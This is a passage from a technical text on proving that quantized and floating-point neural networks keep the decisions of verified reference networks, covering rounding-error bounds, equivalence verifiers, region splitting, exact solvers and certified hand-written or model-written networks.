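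We can add the same allowance for rounding error to an interval pass. After computing the interval for a neuron's sum with outward rounding, we extend it in both directions by γₙ times the largest possible sum of the absolute terms. The wider interval contains the neuron's value in every run. On the example box, the lower limit of o1 drops by less than 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ from 0.31779, so the direct proof that f picks class 1 also holds for f̂ in any summation order.

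### Treating rounding as a change of weights

The rounded sum is also the exact sum of a neuron with slightly different weights, because wᵢxᵢ(1 + θᵢ) equals wᵢ(1 + θᵢ) times xᵢ. Each weight changes by at most a fraction γₙ of its size. If no underflow occurs, the whole floating-point calculation for any given input and run is therefore the exact evaluation of some network close to f. Describing an error as a change to a problem's data is called backward error analysis. Beuzeville and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2025.

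This lets us reuse the earlier methods for comparing networks with different weights. We replace each weight w of f with the interval from w − γₙ|w| to w + γₙ|w| and widen each bias in the same way. The resulting interval neural network contains every floating-point run, even though the weights may differ from one input to the next.

We can also bound the weight gap and the arithmetic gap together. In the simple recursion from the previous section, d was the largest difference entering a layer and m the largest activation of g. For the floating-point run, the difference after the layer is at most

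(1 + γₙ)|W_f| d + (|W_f − W_g| + γₙ|W_f|) m + |b_f − b_g| + γₙ|b_f|.

Each weight now contributes its distance from the rounded weight plus its rounding allowance. The final layer gives τ directly, without a separate bound A. The allowance is negligible when the weights are rounded to whole numbers and the arithmetic is 32-bit, but it could matter if g's weights were very close to f's.

Interval and affine arithmetic can also track rounding errors. Affine arithmetic, which underlies zonotopes, can represent a rounding error as a noise term, so the error can partly cancel when later layers use it more than once. Lauter and Volkova used both to analyse rounding in neural networks in 2020.

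### A bound from the lengths of vectors

The layered bound keeps one number for each neuron. Murray keeps one for each layer, the largest possible length of the vector of errors. The calculation depends on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If D_{ℓ−1} bounds the error entering a ReLU layer and r_{ℓ−1} bounds the length of its exact input, then

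D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ(r_{ℓ−1}).

Here α_ℓ is the spectral norm plus a small allowance for rounding, and β_ℓ is the error the layer adds, which grows with the size of the layer's input. The method also checks at every layer that no operation can overflow, because the error model does not cover overflow.

Murray bounds the error in the lead of one class over another at the output. For a ball that encloses the example box, the bound is about 9 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding the layered bound's limits for o1 and o2 gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁷. The vector method is looser here because a length does not show which neurons the errors affect, or that one hidden neuron is off.

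Murray built the method to certify individual inputs. Given an input x, the certifier has to show that no other input within distance ε receives a different class. In exact arithmetic, it is enough that the lead at x exceeds Lε, where L limits how fast the lead can change. For the floating-point run, the condition becomes

measured lead at x − Lε − E_x − E_ball > 0.

The certifier measures the lead in a floating-point run at x, and E_x bounds the difference between that measured lead and the exact lead at x. The limit L then applies to the exact lead at any nearby input, and E_ball bounds the difference between the exact lead and the floating-point lead at that input.

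A transfer from g to f̂ needs only one of these allowances, E_ball for the whole region. The solver has already proved a lead for g, so there is no measured starting point. The quantity d in the sharpest version of the transfer rule is the sum of E_ball and a bound on how much the change of weights can reduce the lead.

### What the allowance costs

Murray measured how the rounding allowance affected certification on six networks trained to be robust. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that the method certified. "Exact" ignores rounding in the network, "worst case" uses the bounds above, and "measured" also uses information from a 64-bit run.

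| Task | Exact | Worst case | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

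Five of the six networks lost between about 0.2 and 6 percentage points. The network for colour photographs lost 27, although it has the same architecture as the one for 62 classes of characters, which lost just over 1. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to the permitted perturbation. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while Lε grows with the perturbation. The limit on the input's length was 207 times the perturbation for the photographs and 35 times for the characters. On average, the rounding allowance was slightly larger than Lε for the photographs but only 8% of Lε for the characters.

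The measured version runs the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are far smaller. The actual 32-bit error at x is at most the distance between the two runs' last hidden activations plus a worst-case bound on the 64-bit error. The 64-bit run also gives the size of the activations at x, and the certifier extends this to the surrounding ball by adding the most that a perturbation could change them. The measured version recovered about half of the photograph certificates that the worst-case bound had lost, which means that much of the loss came from slack in the bound rather than from errors large enough to change a decision.

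The comparison between two runs at x is less useful for transferring a proof over a region, because it applies only to x. The tighter limits on activation size do help, because they hold throughout the ball. An interval pass can supply similar limits over a box.

The number format mattered more than the measurement method. In 64-bit arithmetic, the certifier lost no certificates to rounding, but in 16-bit arithmetic it could not certify any input in any mode. The example network tolerates 16-bit arithmetic because it is tiny and its lead is large.

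Certifying an input took a few milliseconds. Computing the spectral norms takes longer but happens only once per network. Murray computed them in 64-bit arithmetic with a proved allowance for the error of that calculation, which took 19.5 seconds for the photograph network. An earlier method based on exact fractions took tens of hours.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The error model covers any order of additions, but the machine-checked proof assumes one sequential order. The certifier is a separate Python program that has not been proved correct, so its results also depend on the program having no relevant bugs.

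### Checking the arithmetic by machine

A proof assistant can remove more of these assumptions if it contains a definition of the arithmetic. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. The system evaluates a single description of a network in several ways, for example with exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals.

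Its 32-bit model defines each core operation bit by bit, including how it handles infinities and numbers close to zero. The researchers proved that, when no result overflows or is undefined, each operation equals the exact operation followed by rounding. They also provide lemmas that combine the rounding errors of single operations into a bound for a whole network, so both steps of the argument for γₙ have machine-checked counterparts.

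George and colleagues built interval arithmetic on this model, with 32-bit numbers as endpoints. They proved that the interval computed by each operation contains the corresponding exact results. As with outward rounding in general, this guarantee covers the exact evaluation, so a claim about the floating-point run still needs an error bound or an interval calculation that performs the operations in the same order as the machine.

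The bit-level model is much slower than PyTorch. In one experiment, a stage of a search for a safe controller took about 1,212 seconds with the model and about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. The researchers used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers to recompute the bounds for a benchmark of 30 verification problems on digit classifiers. Plain intervals proved none of the 30 properties, and a method with linear bounds proved six. Lean's proof checker cannot verify arithmetic on the built-in numbers, so these results depend on the runtime behaving as expected.

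The system also assumes that its 32-bit model agrees with real hardware. Programs for graphics processors may use different algorithms or orders of addition, and Lean does not verify these programs. George and colleagues require the conditions for agreement, including the rounding mode and the order of additions, to be stated explicitly. If developers have only tested that a program meets those conditions, the system still records the agreement as an assumption.

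## Inputs on which the bound cannot decide

A transfer proof can fail on a region either because f and g make different decisions somewhere in it, or because they agree everywhere but the bound is too loose to prove it. We can't tell from the failed inequality which case holds. For example, the inequality failed earlier both at (0.50, 0.51), where f and g disagree, and at (0.49, 0.515), where they agree.

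### Searching for a disagreement

The next step that needs the least computation is to look for an input on which the two networks decide differently. Candidates can come from the solver's counterexample, random samples, or a search that follows the gradient of the outputs towards a change of decision. Huang and colleagues use this kind of gradient-based search to speed up their verifier for quantized networks. If the decisions differ at some candidate, no tighter bound can make the proof succeed for that region.

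Every reported counterexample is worth running through both networks, because verifiers sometimes report false ones. Teuber, Kern and colleagues compared several tools on pairs of original and pruned networks. Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, returned counterexamples for 13 queries on which all the other tools had proved equivalence.

Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. In the same comparison, the researchers used 701 queries to check whether the outputs of a digit classifier and its pruned copy stay within 1 of each other around a given image. With two minutes per query, their tool VeryDiff proved the property for 352 queries and found counterexamples for 62, leaving 287 undecided. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 110 queries, so at least 48 of the 287 undecided queries have counterexamples that VeryDiff missed.

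### Splitting the region

If no disagreement turns up, smaller regions may give tighter bounds. The procedure is:

1. Compute g's smallest lead and the bound τ on the region.
2. If the lead exceeds 2τ, the region is proved.
3. Otherwise, cut the region in half along one input and treat each half in the same way.
4. Stop when every piece is proved, when a disagreement turns up, or when time runs out.

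The pieces together cover the original region, so proofs for all of them amount to a proof for the whole.

On the box with x1 between 0.2 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.16, the smallest lead of g is 0.04, at (0.2, 0.16). Difference tracking gives a weight gap of at most 0.0242, so the rule requires a lead above 0.0483, which is more than g has there. Even the exact maximum of the gap, 0.0204, would be slightly too large. The proof fails because g's lead is smallest where x1 is 0.2, while the gap is largest where x1 is 1.

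Splitting the box at x1 = 0.6 separates the two. In the left half, the lead is still at least 0.04, but the gap is at most 0.0162, so a lead above 0.0325 is enough. In the right half, the gap is at most 0.0205 and the lead is at least 0.44. Both halves pass, with ample room for 32-bit rounding error. In larger networks, splitting also helps because a neuron that is unstable over the whole region may be always on or always off within a piece.

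Splitting the input region into smaller boxes cannot remove the undecided strip along the boundary, because g has no lead on any box that touches the line x1 = x2. The line runs through 10 of the 100 boxes when each input's range is split into ten pieces, and through 20 of the 400 boxes when it is split into twenty.

Under the 2τ rule, the undecided strip shrinks from 19% of the unit square towards 7.5% as the boxes get smaller. The limit is this high because the rule still counts the largest change in any output twice. If we instead bound the change in the lead, the undecided area shrinks towards just under 2%, which is exactly the area where f and g disagree. Arithmetic error also limits how far the area can shrink, because the allowance for rounding does not fall to zero with the size of the box.

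The number of boxes is the main obstacle. Dividing each input's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two inputs and 100,000 for five, the number of inputs in ACAS Xu. An image of 28 × 28 pixels would need 10^784 boxes. Even a single cut per pixel gives 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

Tools therefore split only the pieces that fail, and only along inputs that seem to matter. Like ReluDiff, VeryDiff halves the range of the input with the largest estimated influence. Its estimate includes the input's effect through the error terms that unstable neurons add. VeryDiff's splitting is not guaranteed to finish.

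### Exact solvers

For the pieces that remain, an exact solver can replace the bounds. The usual choice is a mixed-integer linear program like the one Zhang and colleagues use in QEBVerif, in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The program represents y = relu(z) with a binary variable a and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

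If a is 0, the constraints force y = 0 and z ≤ 0. If a is 1, they force y = z and z ≥ 0. An interval pass can compute the bounds l and u. A neuron that is always on or always off needs no binary variable.

To compare the networks f and g, we encode both with the same input variables and ask the solver for an input where g picks class c but some other output j of f satisfies f_j ≥ f_c − 2A, where A bounds the arithmetic gap. If no such input exists, the floating-point run picks c wherever g does. If the solver has already shown that g picks c throughout the piece, we can leave g out, which leaves ordinary verification of f on a small region.

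The search can double with each binary variable, and it grows faster if g also rounds its activations. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, count b binary variables for the steps of a b-bit activation and two for clipping, so an 8-bit neuron needs ten, while an ordinary ReLU needs one.

### Geometric path enumeration

Geometric path enumeration, another exact method, follows whole sets of inputs through a network. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues extended it from one network to two. It starts with the input region and applies each layer's weights to the set, which is exact because the operation is linear. At an unstable ReLU, it splits the set into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off. When a part reaches the end of the first network, the method passes the corresponding inputs through the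 second.

On every final piece, both networks are linear functions of the same inputs. A linear program can then find the largest difference between their outputs or check whether their decisions agree. In the example, the three cuts are lines through the origin, so the pieces depend only on the ratio x2/x1:

| x2/x1 | Decision of g | Decision of f |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | class 1 | class 1 |
| 1 to 1.031 | class 2 | class 1 |
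| 1.031 to 1.052 | class 2 | class 1 up to 1.041, then class 2 |
| above 1.052 | class 2 | class 2 |

This settles every input in the square, including those next to the boundary.

The cuts in the example lie close together because f and g have similar weights. If the weights were even closer, as after conversion from 32 to 16 bits, the pieces between the cuts would be extremely thin. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues report that such thin pieces can double the work and make linear-programming solvers unreliable. One solver returned drastically different maxima for the same problem, depending on the queries it had processed before. They therefore use an exact rational solver to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it, and they recommend difference tracking for weights that differ only by truncation.

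Larger weight changes favour enumeration. The researchers retrained an ACAS Xu network until its weights differed from the original's by about 0.48 on average. Their enumeration tool, NNEquiv, proved in 167 seconds that the two networks' outputs stayed within 0.05 of each other. A mixed-integer encoding did not finish in three hours, and ReluDiff timed out on tight limits. Rounding to whole numbers would change weights by about 0.25 on average if their fractional parts were evenly spread. That is much closer to this case than to truncation, which changed weights by about 0.0001 on average.

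Pure enumeration is slow. NNEquiv gains most of its speed by first approximating unstable neurons with zonotopes and making exact cuts only where the approximation cannot prove the property. This reduced the total time on nine benchmarks from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. In the 2024 comparison, however, NNEquiv proved none of the 701 queries on the pruned digit classifiers within two minutes.

### Checking every input in a finite set

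If the network can receive only finitely many inputs, we can check each one separately as a box of zero width. We can compute both networks' outputs with exact fractions, which avoids any loss from interval arithmetic and leaves only the rounding error of the run. The run makes the same decision as f wherever f's lead exceeds the rounding allowance.

Suppose the example's inputs come from a sensor that reports multiples of 1/256 between 0 and 1. There are 257² = 66,049 possible pairs. If ties go to class 1, f and g disagree on 1,175 of them, or about 1.8%. Apart from (0, 0), where every output is exactly zero, the smallest lead of f on any pair is about 9 × 10⁻⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change a lead by at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the floating-point run makes the same decision as f on every pair. A system could therefore store the complete list of 1,175 exceptions and treat them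 separately.

Even with inputs this coarse, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check. Five inputs with 256 values each give about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take nearly 13 days to check at a million per second. A 28 × 28 image with 256 grey levels has about 10^1888 combinations. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call exhaustive search infeasible for this reason. Structure in the network can reduce the work, though, as it did for the address-routing network of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

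### Restricting the claim to confident inputs

f and g usually disagree somewhere in a large region, so no method can prove that they agree on all of it. They may still agree on every input where the reference network is confident. Teuber, Kern and colleagues call this δ-top-1 equivalence, where δ is the lowest probability the reference network can assign to its chosen class for an input to count as confident.

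Using f as the reference is convenient for a transfer. If the run of f is at least 90% confident, with a small allowance for rounding, it picks the same class as g, and the solver has verified g's decision. With g as the reference, the system would also have to run g to find out whether the guarantee applies.

VeryDiff proves such claims with differential zonotopes. It passes one zonotope through each network and computes a third for the difference between them, layer by layer, using the recursion for differences. All three share the same noise terms for the input. A neuron can be on, off or unstable in each network, and six of the nine combinations need no further approximation. The other three add a noise term.

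At the output, a linear program computes the largest amount by which class j can beat class k in the other network. Its constraints are that k leads every other class in the reference network by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), and that the three zonotopes are consistent with one another. If this amount is not positive for any pair of classes, the claim holds.

The lead condition is looser than the confidence condition when there are more than two classes. With five classes and δ = 0.9, it admits inputs on which the reference is only 69% confident, because the four other classes can each trail by only the minimum amount. VeryDiff may therefore report a counterexample that the claim does not cover. This happened at first on 62 queries about the particle-jet networks, and further search found a real counterexample for 52 of them.

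Most of the claims about those networks were false, with real counterexamples for 1,427 of 1,600 queries. Pruning had reduced the accuracy of some of the networks from about 75% to 35%, and some queries covered inputs up to three standard deviations from the mean.

On the queries that both tools proved, VeryDiff was a median of 324.5 times faster than α,β-CROWN. Difference tracking contributed more to speed than to the number of proofs. VeryDiff proved 70 queries both with and without it, seven only with it, and three only without it. At 99% confidence, difference tracking made proofs up to 677 times faster. In one case, VeryDiff proved a claim at 90% confidence in 300 seconds with difference tracking, but without it had covered only 19% of the input space after ten minutes. The advantage shrank as δ approached 1, as the weights moved further apart, and as the networks went from two hidden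 layers to four.

### Correcting doubtful decisions at run time

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, CoMPAQt, computes the confidence level above which the quantized network and the original never disagree, instead of trying to prove the claim for a level chosen in advance. The aim is to run the quantized network and still get the original's decisions. For each class c, they define d_c as the largest lead c has in the quantized network on any input that the original assigns to another class. If the quantized network classifies an input as c with a lead above d_c, the original does too.

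In the example, d_1 is 0 because f always agrees when g picks class 1. The value of d_2 is about 0.040, which g's lead approaches at x2 = 1 just before f switches to class 2. Someone who has verified g but runs f can reverse the roles of the two networks. Whenever f picks class 2, g does too, and when f picks class 1 with a lead above 0.0505, g also picks class 1. The 2τ rule would require a lead of 0.099. The allowance for 32-bit rounding adds about a millionth. When f picks class 1 with a lead below the 0.0505 threshold, the system could run g and use its verified decision.

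CoMPAQt computes d_c over the entire input space with a mixed-integer program that contains both networks. To avoid b binary variables per neuron, it encloses the steps of each rounded activation in a narrow sloping band. It also uses interval arithmetic and short exact searches to bound the difference between each pair of matching neurons, and adds these bounds as constraints. In a test on a credit-default network with 16-bit quantization, these constraints reduced the computed bound from 5.54 to 0.23. If the solver runs out of time, its current upper limit is still a valid, though looser, threshold.

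The table shows results for three networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each entry gives the threshold, averaged over the classes, and the share of test inputs whose lead exceeded it.

| Task | 8 bits | 12 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.47; 64% | 0.11; 96% | 0.007; 99.7% |
| Credit default | 0.93; 81% | 0.08; 99% | 0.005; 99.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.85; 14% | 0.16; 91% | 0.012; 99.4% |

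For the remaining inputs, CoMPAQt moves to a more precise network. It starts at 8 bits and accepts the decision if the lead is large enough. Otherwise it picks the next precision whose threshold lies below the current lead, and it runs the original network if no quantized one gives a guarantee. The final decision always matches the original's. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen estimate computation from the number of bits in each multiplication, and by this measure the procedure used 4.27 times less computation than the original network on average. For the digit network above, starting at 12 bits took less computation because the 8-bit network could guarantee so few decisions.

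In another test, on 10,000 simulated aircraft encounters with five small networks trained from ACAS Xu, the corrected system followed the same paths as the original networks every time. The 8-bit networks alone deviated by an average of 72,104 feet (about 22 kilometres).

An alternative for small devices uses several 8-bit or 12-bit networks and accepts the first decision that clears its network's threshold. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the later networks come from separate training runs and clearing a threshold only shows that a network agrees with its own full-precision version.

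CoMPAQt treats the original network's values as real numbers, so its guarantee applies to exact evaluation. To cover the floating-point run, the program would have to count an input as a disagreement whenever f's lead over some rival is within the rounding allowance. Teuber, Kern and colleagues note that none of the equivalence verifiers available to them, including those for enumeration and mixed-integer programs, came with a principled argument for soundness in floating point either.

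### Choosing a finer grid

If too many inputs remain undecided, we can round f more finely. Halving the grid step halves the worst-case error in each weight. Every term in the recursion for the difference contains either a weight error or a difference caused by earlier errors, so τ also falls by roughly half. Similarly, four more bits make the step 16 times smaller, and CoMPAQt's thresholds in the table fall by factors of about 12 to 16.

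An individual network may respond less evenly to finer rounding. In the example, steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 all give the same g as whole numbers do, because every weight of f is closest to −1, 0 or 1. At 1/32 the weights change, the largest error falls from 0.03 to about 0.011, and the share of the square on which f and g disagree drops from just under 2% to about 0.35%.

But the finer g is harder to understand. All eight weights are now nonzero, and the network picks class 1 until x2 exceeds x1 by about 4.9%. Nobody could read that rule off the weights. In larger networks, a finer grid also leaves fewer zero weights, so the solver has more connections to handle. If g rounds its activations too, each extra bit adds one binary variable per neuron to an exact encoding.

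Each change of grid produces a new g, for which the solver has to prove the decision again. Computing τ takes far less work than that proof, so one can compute τ for several grids first and give the solver the coarsest g whose lead is likely to exceed 2τ.

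## Verified results carried to the running network

Four studies carry a proof to a network that can run. Each starts by verifying an exact-arithmetic model, the running network itself, an idealised controller, or a simplified description of a small transformer. None starts from a rounded copy of a trained network, such as g.

### Networks that a language model wrote

The certificates of Bhattacharjee and colleagues involve no weight gap. A language model wrote 15 small networks, and the researchers compared the exact evaluation of each with the task's specification. They proved 12 networks correct on every input of a stated domain. For a thirteenth, which calculates income tax, they proved a bound on the error. The last two decode noisy signals and detect motion. Even the best possible method sometimes gets these tasks wrong, so the researchers measured how close the networks come to that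 method's performance.

The way a proof covers its domain depends on the task. Six of the 12 show the range:

| Network | Domain | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 inputs | try every input | 4.5 s |
| Day of the week | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | try every input | 8 s |
| Sudoku checker | all 9^81 filled grids | compare the weights with a template, then count | under 1 s |
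| Chess check detector | boards with one white king and the kings apart | SMT solver | 63 s |
| Gene finder | DNA of any length | follow all 3 reachable internal states | under 1 s |
| Shortest paths | graphs of any size, distances up to 4,096 | check one update on 17 million pairs of numbers, then use induction | 2 s |

The day-of-week network needed a correction first. The language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by a day.

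For 11 of the 12 networks, the exactness theorem shows that the proof also holds for the 32-bit run, because the arithmetic is exact in any order of addition. The largest sum in any of these networks with a fixed input size is about 1.3 million grid units, well below the limit of 16.8 million.

The same networks can fail in a narrower format. The shortest-path network stores 4,096 minus the distance, but between 2,048 and 4,096 the 16-bit IEEE format can represent only even integers. On a path with edges of length 5, the first stored value should be 4,091, so the network is wrong from the first step. A network that measures distances in mazes first fails after 684 steps in 16-bit IEEE arithmetic and after 88 in bfloat16, a format with only 8 significant binary digits. The researchers later traced the stored values in exact integers and found that each failure occurs at the first step where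 the format cannot represent a value exactly.

### Error bounds for Roman numerals and income tax

The early layers of the Roman-numeral reader meet the exactness condition, and only the last layer, which has weights such as 0.01, introduces rounding error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added the exact error of the stored network to the layered bound on rounding. The total is at most 0.0088 for every numeral from 1 to 3,999. Any error below 0.5 leaves the nearest whole number unchanged, so the 32-bit network reads every numeral correctly.

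The tax network has much less room. It implements the 2024 United States rate schedule for incomes up to $2 million:

| Error in the tax | Single | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation | $0.021 | $0.013 |
| Any 32-bit run, proved | $1.90 | $1.84 |

In PyTorch's order of addition alone, the largest error at any whole-dollar income was $0.18.

Most of the lost precision comes from how the network selects the filing status. It subtracts 30 from certain sums and adds 30 back when the status matches. Incomes enter in units of $100,000, so each 30 stands for $3 million. The two terms cancel in the result, but the rounding bound depends on their absolute values, which do not cancel. A network that selected the status differently could have a much smaller bound while computing the same tax.

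The researchers then gave 30 new specifications to fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5, which had to submit weights without running the network. They certified 25 of the first submissions as exact in any order of addition: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables and five calendars. The other five were tax schedules, for which the researchers had set an error limit of $1. All five passed a test at every whole dollar up to $2 million, with errors of at most $0.11. But the layered bounds ranged from $0.94 to $2.63, so only one of the five is proven to stay within $1 in every order.

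Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, passed 23 of the same 30 specifications, and 25 with longer reasoning and the ability to run its code.

### What the certificates leave to the user

Other networks also fail without warning outside their domains, as the calendar and tax networks do. The Sudoku checker reports an incomplete grid as invalid, an error that counting the filled cells would catch. The gene finder labels an unknown letter as outside a gene. The shortest-path network returns 4,096 for any distance above that, so the user can check the output instead of the input.

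A certificate also depends on the specification. The tax network would still be certified if Congress changed the rates, because the proof compares the network only with the 2024 schedule. The tax figures had come from the language model's memory, so the researchers had to check all 14 thresholds and both standard deductions against the tax authority's announcement.

### Why trained weights cost more

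Trained weights usually have too many binary digits for the exactness theorem to apply, so a proof about a trained network usually needs an error bound, although most of the written networks did not need one.

Written networks also have fewer cases to check. In the card-number network, each digit adds a whole number to a running total that all the hidden neurons share. Many strings produce the same total, so the 10^16 strings reduce to only 145 states. In a trained network of the same size, each of the 192 hidden neurons would have its own weight for each digit in each position. Different strings would usually produce different hidden values, so the proof could merge few of them.

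Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not have certified a trained version of this network, because gradient descent on the same architecture never produced one that worked. Scores were between 49.3% and 51.0% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Training did succeed on Sudoku, with 100% on every kind of test grid, but the template proof would not apply to that network because it requires knowing what each weight should be.

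Rounding a trained network's weights to a coarse grid makes them shorter to write down, but it makes different strings produce the same hidden values only if many weights happen to round to the same number.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler than a written network when the rule is used on its own. They suggest written networks for cases that require a network, such as hardware that runs only networks.

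### Running the network in every reachable state

When a network can face only a finite set of situations, a verifier can run the network itself in each one. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) does this for policies, which are networks that choose an action in each state of an environment. A language model wrote all the weights. The tool COOL-MC then ran the network in the starting state, added every state that the chosen action could lead to, and repeated this until it had covered all reachable states. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The model checker Storm computed the probability that this chain meets a requirement.

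The method uses no rounded copy and no interval argument, because COOL-MC queries the same network that the procedure returns. Gross allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for numerical error in Storm's probabilities, not for rounding inside the network. On another machine, the result holds if the network still chooses the same action in every reachable state. The inputs are whole numbers, so the exactness theorem would guarantee the same choices for a policy whose weights are small whole numbers.

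Two language models each wrote three policies for each of three environments: a slippery grid, a taxi service and a simple stock market. All 18 policies, as first written, reached the best possible probability of success. Two of the taxi policies chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet they completed both of their jobs with probability 1 because their poor choices were in states that did not affect the outcome.

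In a later test, Gross required that the taxi never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before it had finished both jobs. One policy met this requirement with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights, using a list of the states where the policy chose badly. The share of optimal choices rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model restored that probability to 1. All six runs with this requirement ended with a policy that met it.

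The same could happen when someone replaces g with f. A safety property can fail even when the two networks rarely disagree, since one changed action in a state the system always passes through can be enough to break it. Disagreements in states the system never reaches do not affect the property.

The guarantee does not extend to a changed task. Gross took the six taxi policies written for two jobs and checked them on a version with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1. The other two had probability 0 of completing all three, because they failed in states that the two-job version never reaches.

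These results also assume that the formal model describes the environment correctly. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. This state-by-state check would be impossible with continuous measurements.

### Controllers with a proved tolerance for error

A safety proof can also allow for error from the start. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) verified controllers in exact arithmetic and then generated fixed-point versions. A fixed-point number has a set number of binary digits after the point, so the limit on its rounding error is the same whatever the size of the number.

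The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state and comes with a proof that following it keeps the system safe indefinitely. It then has three steps:

1. Check that the envelope leaves room for error, so that every state has some action that remains permitted when an error of up to δ changes it.
2. Prove that the network always chooses such an action.
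3. Generate fixed-point code whose output lies within δ of the exact evaluation.

The last step uses Daisy, a tool that bounds rounding errors with interval or affine arithmetic and chooses how many bits each variable needs.

A robot approaching a wall shows why the first step matters. If the robot can only move forward or stop, its only safe speed at the wall is 0, and any positive error causes a collision, whatever the controller. Letting the robot reverse solves this. At distance p from the wall, the example controller sets the speed towards it to 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), so at the wall the robot backs away at 0.5. Even if the sensor reads 0.25 too far and the output is 0.25 too high, the speed there is about −0.006. Teuber and colleagues proved the controller safe with both errors at distances up to 100. With Daisy, the controller then needed at most 17 bits instead of 32, which cut its running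 time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

The method was applied to networks for cruise control and for vertical collision avoidance in aircraft. One cruise-control network outputs an acceleration, with an allowed error of 1.0. Another chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating, with an allowed error of 0.01 in its outputs. The table compares the time to verify each network with and without the error, and gives the number of bits needed if every variable has the same length.

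| Network | Exact proof | Proof with error | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 |

Adding the error made the proofs slower but still practical. Choosing a separate length for each variable saved little hardware, reducing the total number of bits by 2% to 6%, and barely changed the running time. Even with an allowed error of 1.0, the first cruise-control network still had variables of 31 and 32 bits, possibly because loose intervals overestimate the largest value a fixed-point variable must hold and so give it more digits than it needs. Teuber and colleagues rejected another tool, Aster, for deeper networks because of such loose ranges.

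The first step exposed a fault in an earlier safety proof. The original envelope for continuous cruise control allowed the car to get so close to the one in front that only braking at full strength would prevent a crash, so any error that weakened the braking would invalidate the guarantee. The researchers had to revise the envelope and prove it safe again before they could verify the network. In the aircraft system, the full combination of networks is unsafe, so the guarantee covers only the two in the table.

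For networks that choose between actions, this method is less strict than the 2τ rule. If each output can be off by up to 0.01, the network could select any action that scores within 0.02 of the best. The proof must show that all of these actions are safe, but not that the decision stays the same. It can therefore cover inputs on the boundary between two decisions, where identical decisions cannot be proved.

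The same approach would work for a rounded network. A solver would prove that g stays safe when its outputs change by up to τ, and difference tracking and the arithmetic bound would show that the run of f stays within τ of g. The result would still assume that the model of the vehicles' motion is accurate and that the compiler and hardware follow the generated code.

### Accuracy guarantees from a simplified description

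Rounding is not the only way to simplify a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a network works, together with a worst-case bound on whatever the explanation leaves out. (Jason Gross led this study; Dennis Gross wrote the one on policies.)

Each of 151 small transformers was trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network gives larger numbers more attention and then copies the number with the most attention. A 64 × 64 table of scores determines the attention. One pattern, in which a number's score depends only on its own size, accounts for nearly all of the table. In the table's singular value decomposition, this pattern's singular value is about 620 times the next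 largest.

The proof keeps the simple pattern and assumes the leftover scores take the worst values their bound allows. An input counts as correct only if the right answer still has the highest score. The share of inputs that pass is a guaranteed lower bound on the original network's accuracy. This is a margin test like the 2τ rule, except that the proof counts the inputs that pass instead of requiring every input in a region to pass. A separate part of the proof accounts for the difference between floating-point and real numbers.

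Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the guarantee:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Consider three different numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Consider pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Use a cheaper bound on the leftover scores | 2^21 | 31.6% |

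The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than 5 percentage points. It works because a network of this kind that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on mixtures of those inputs. The shorter proofs lose far more on the same networks.

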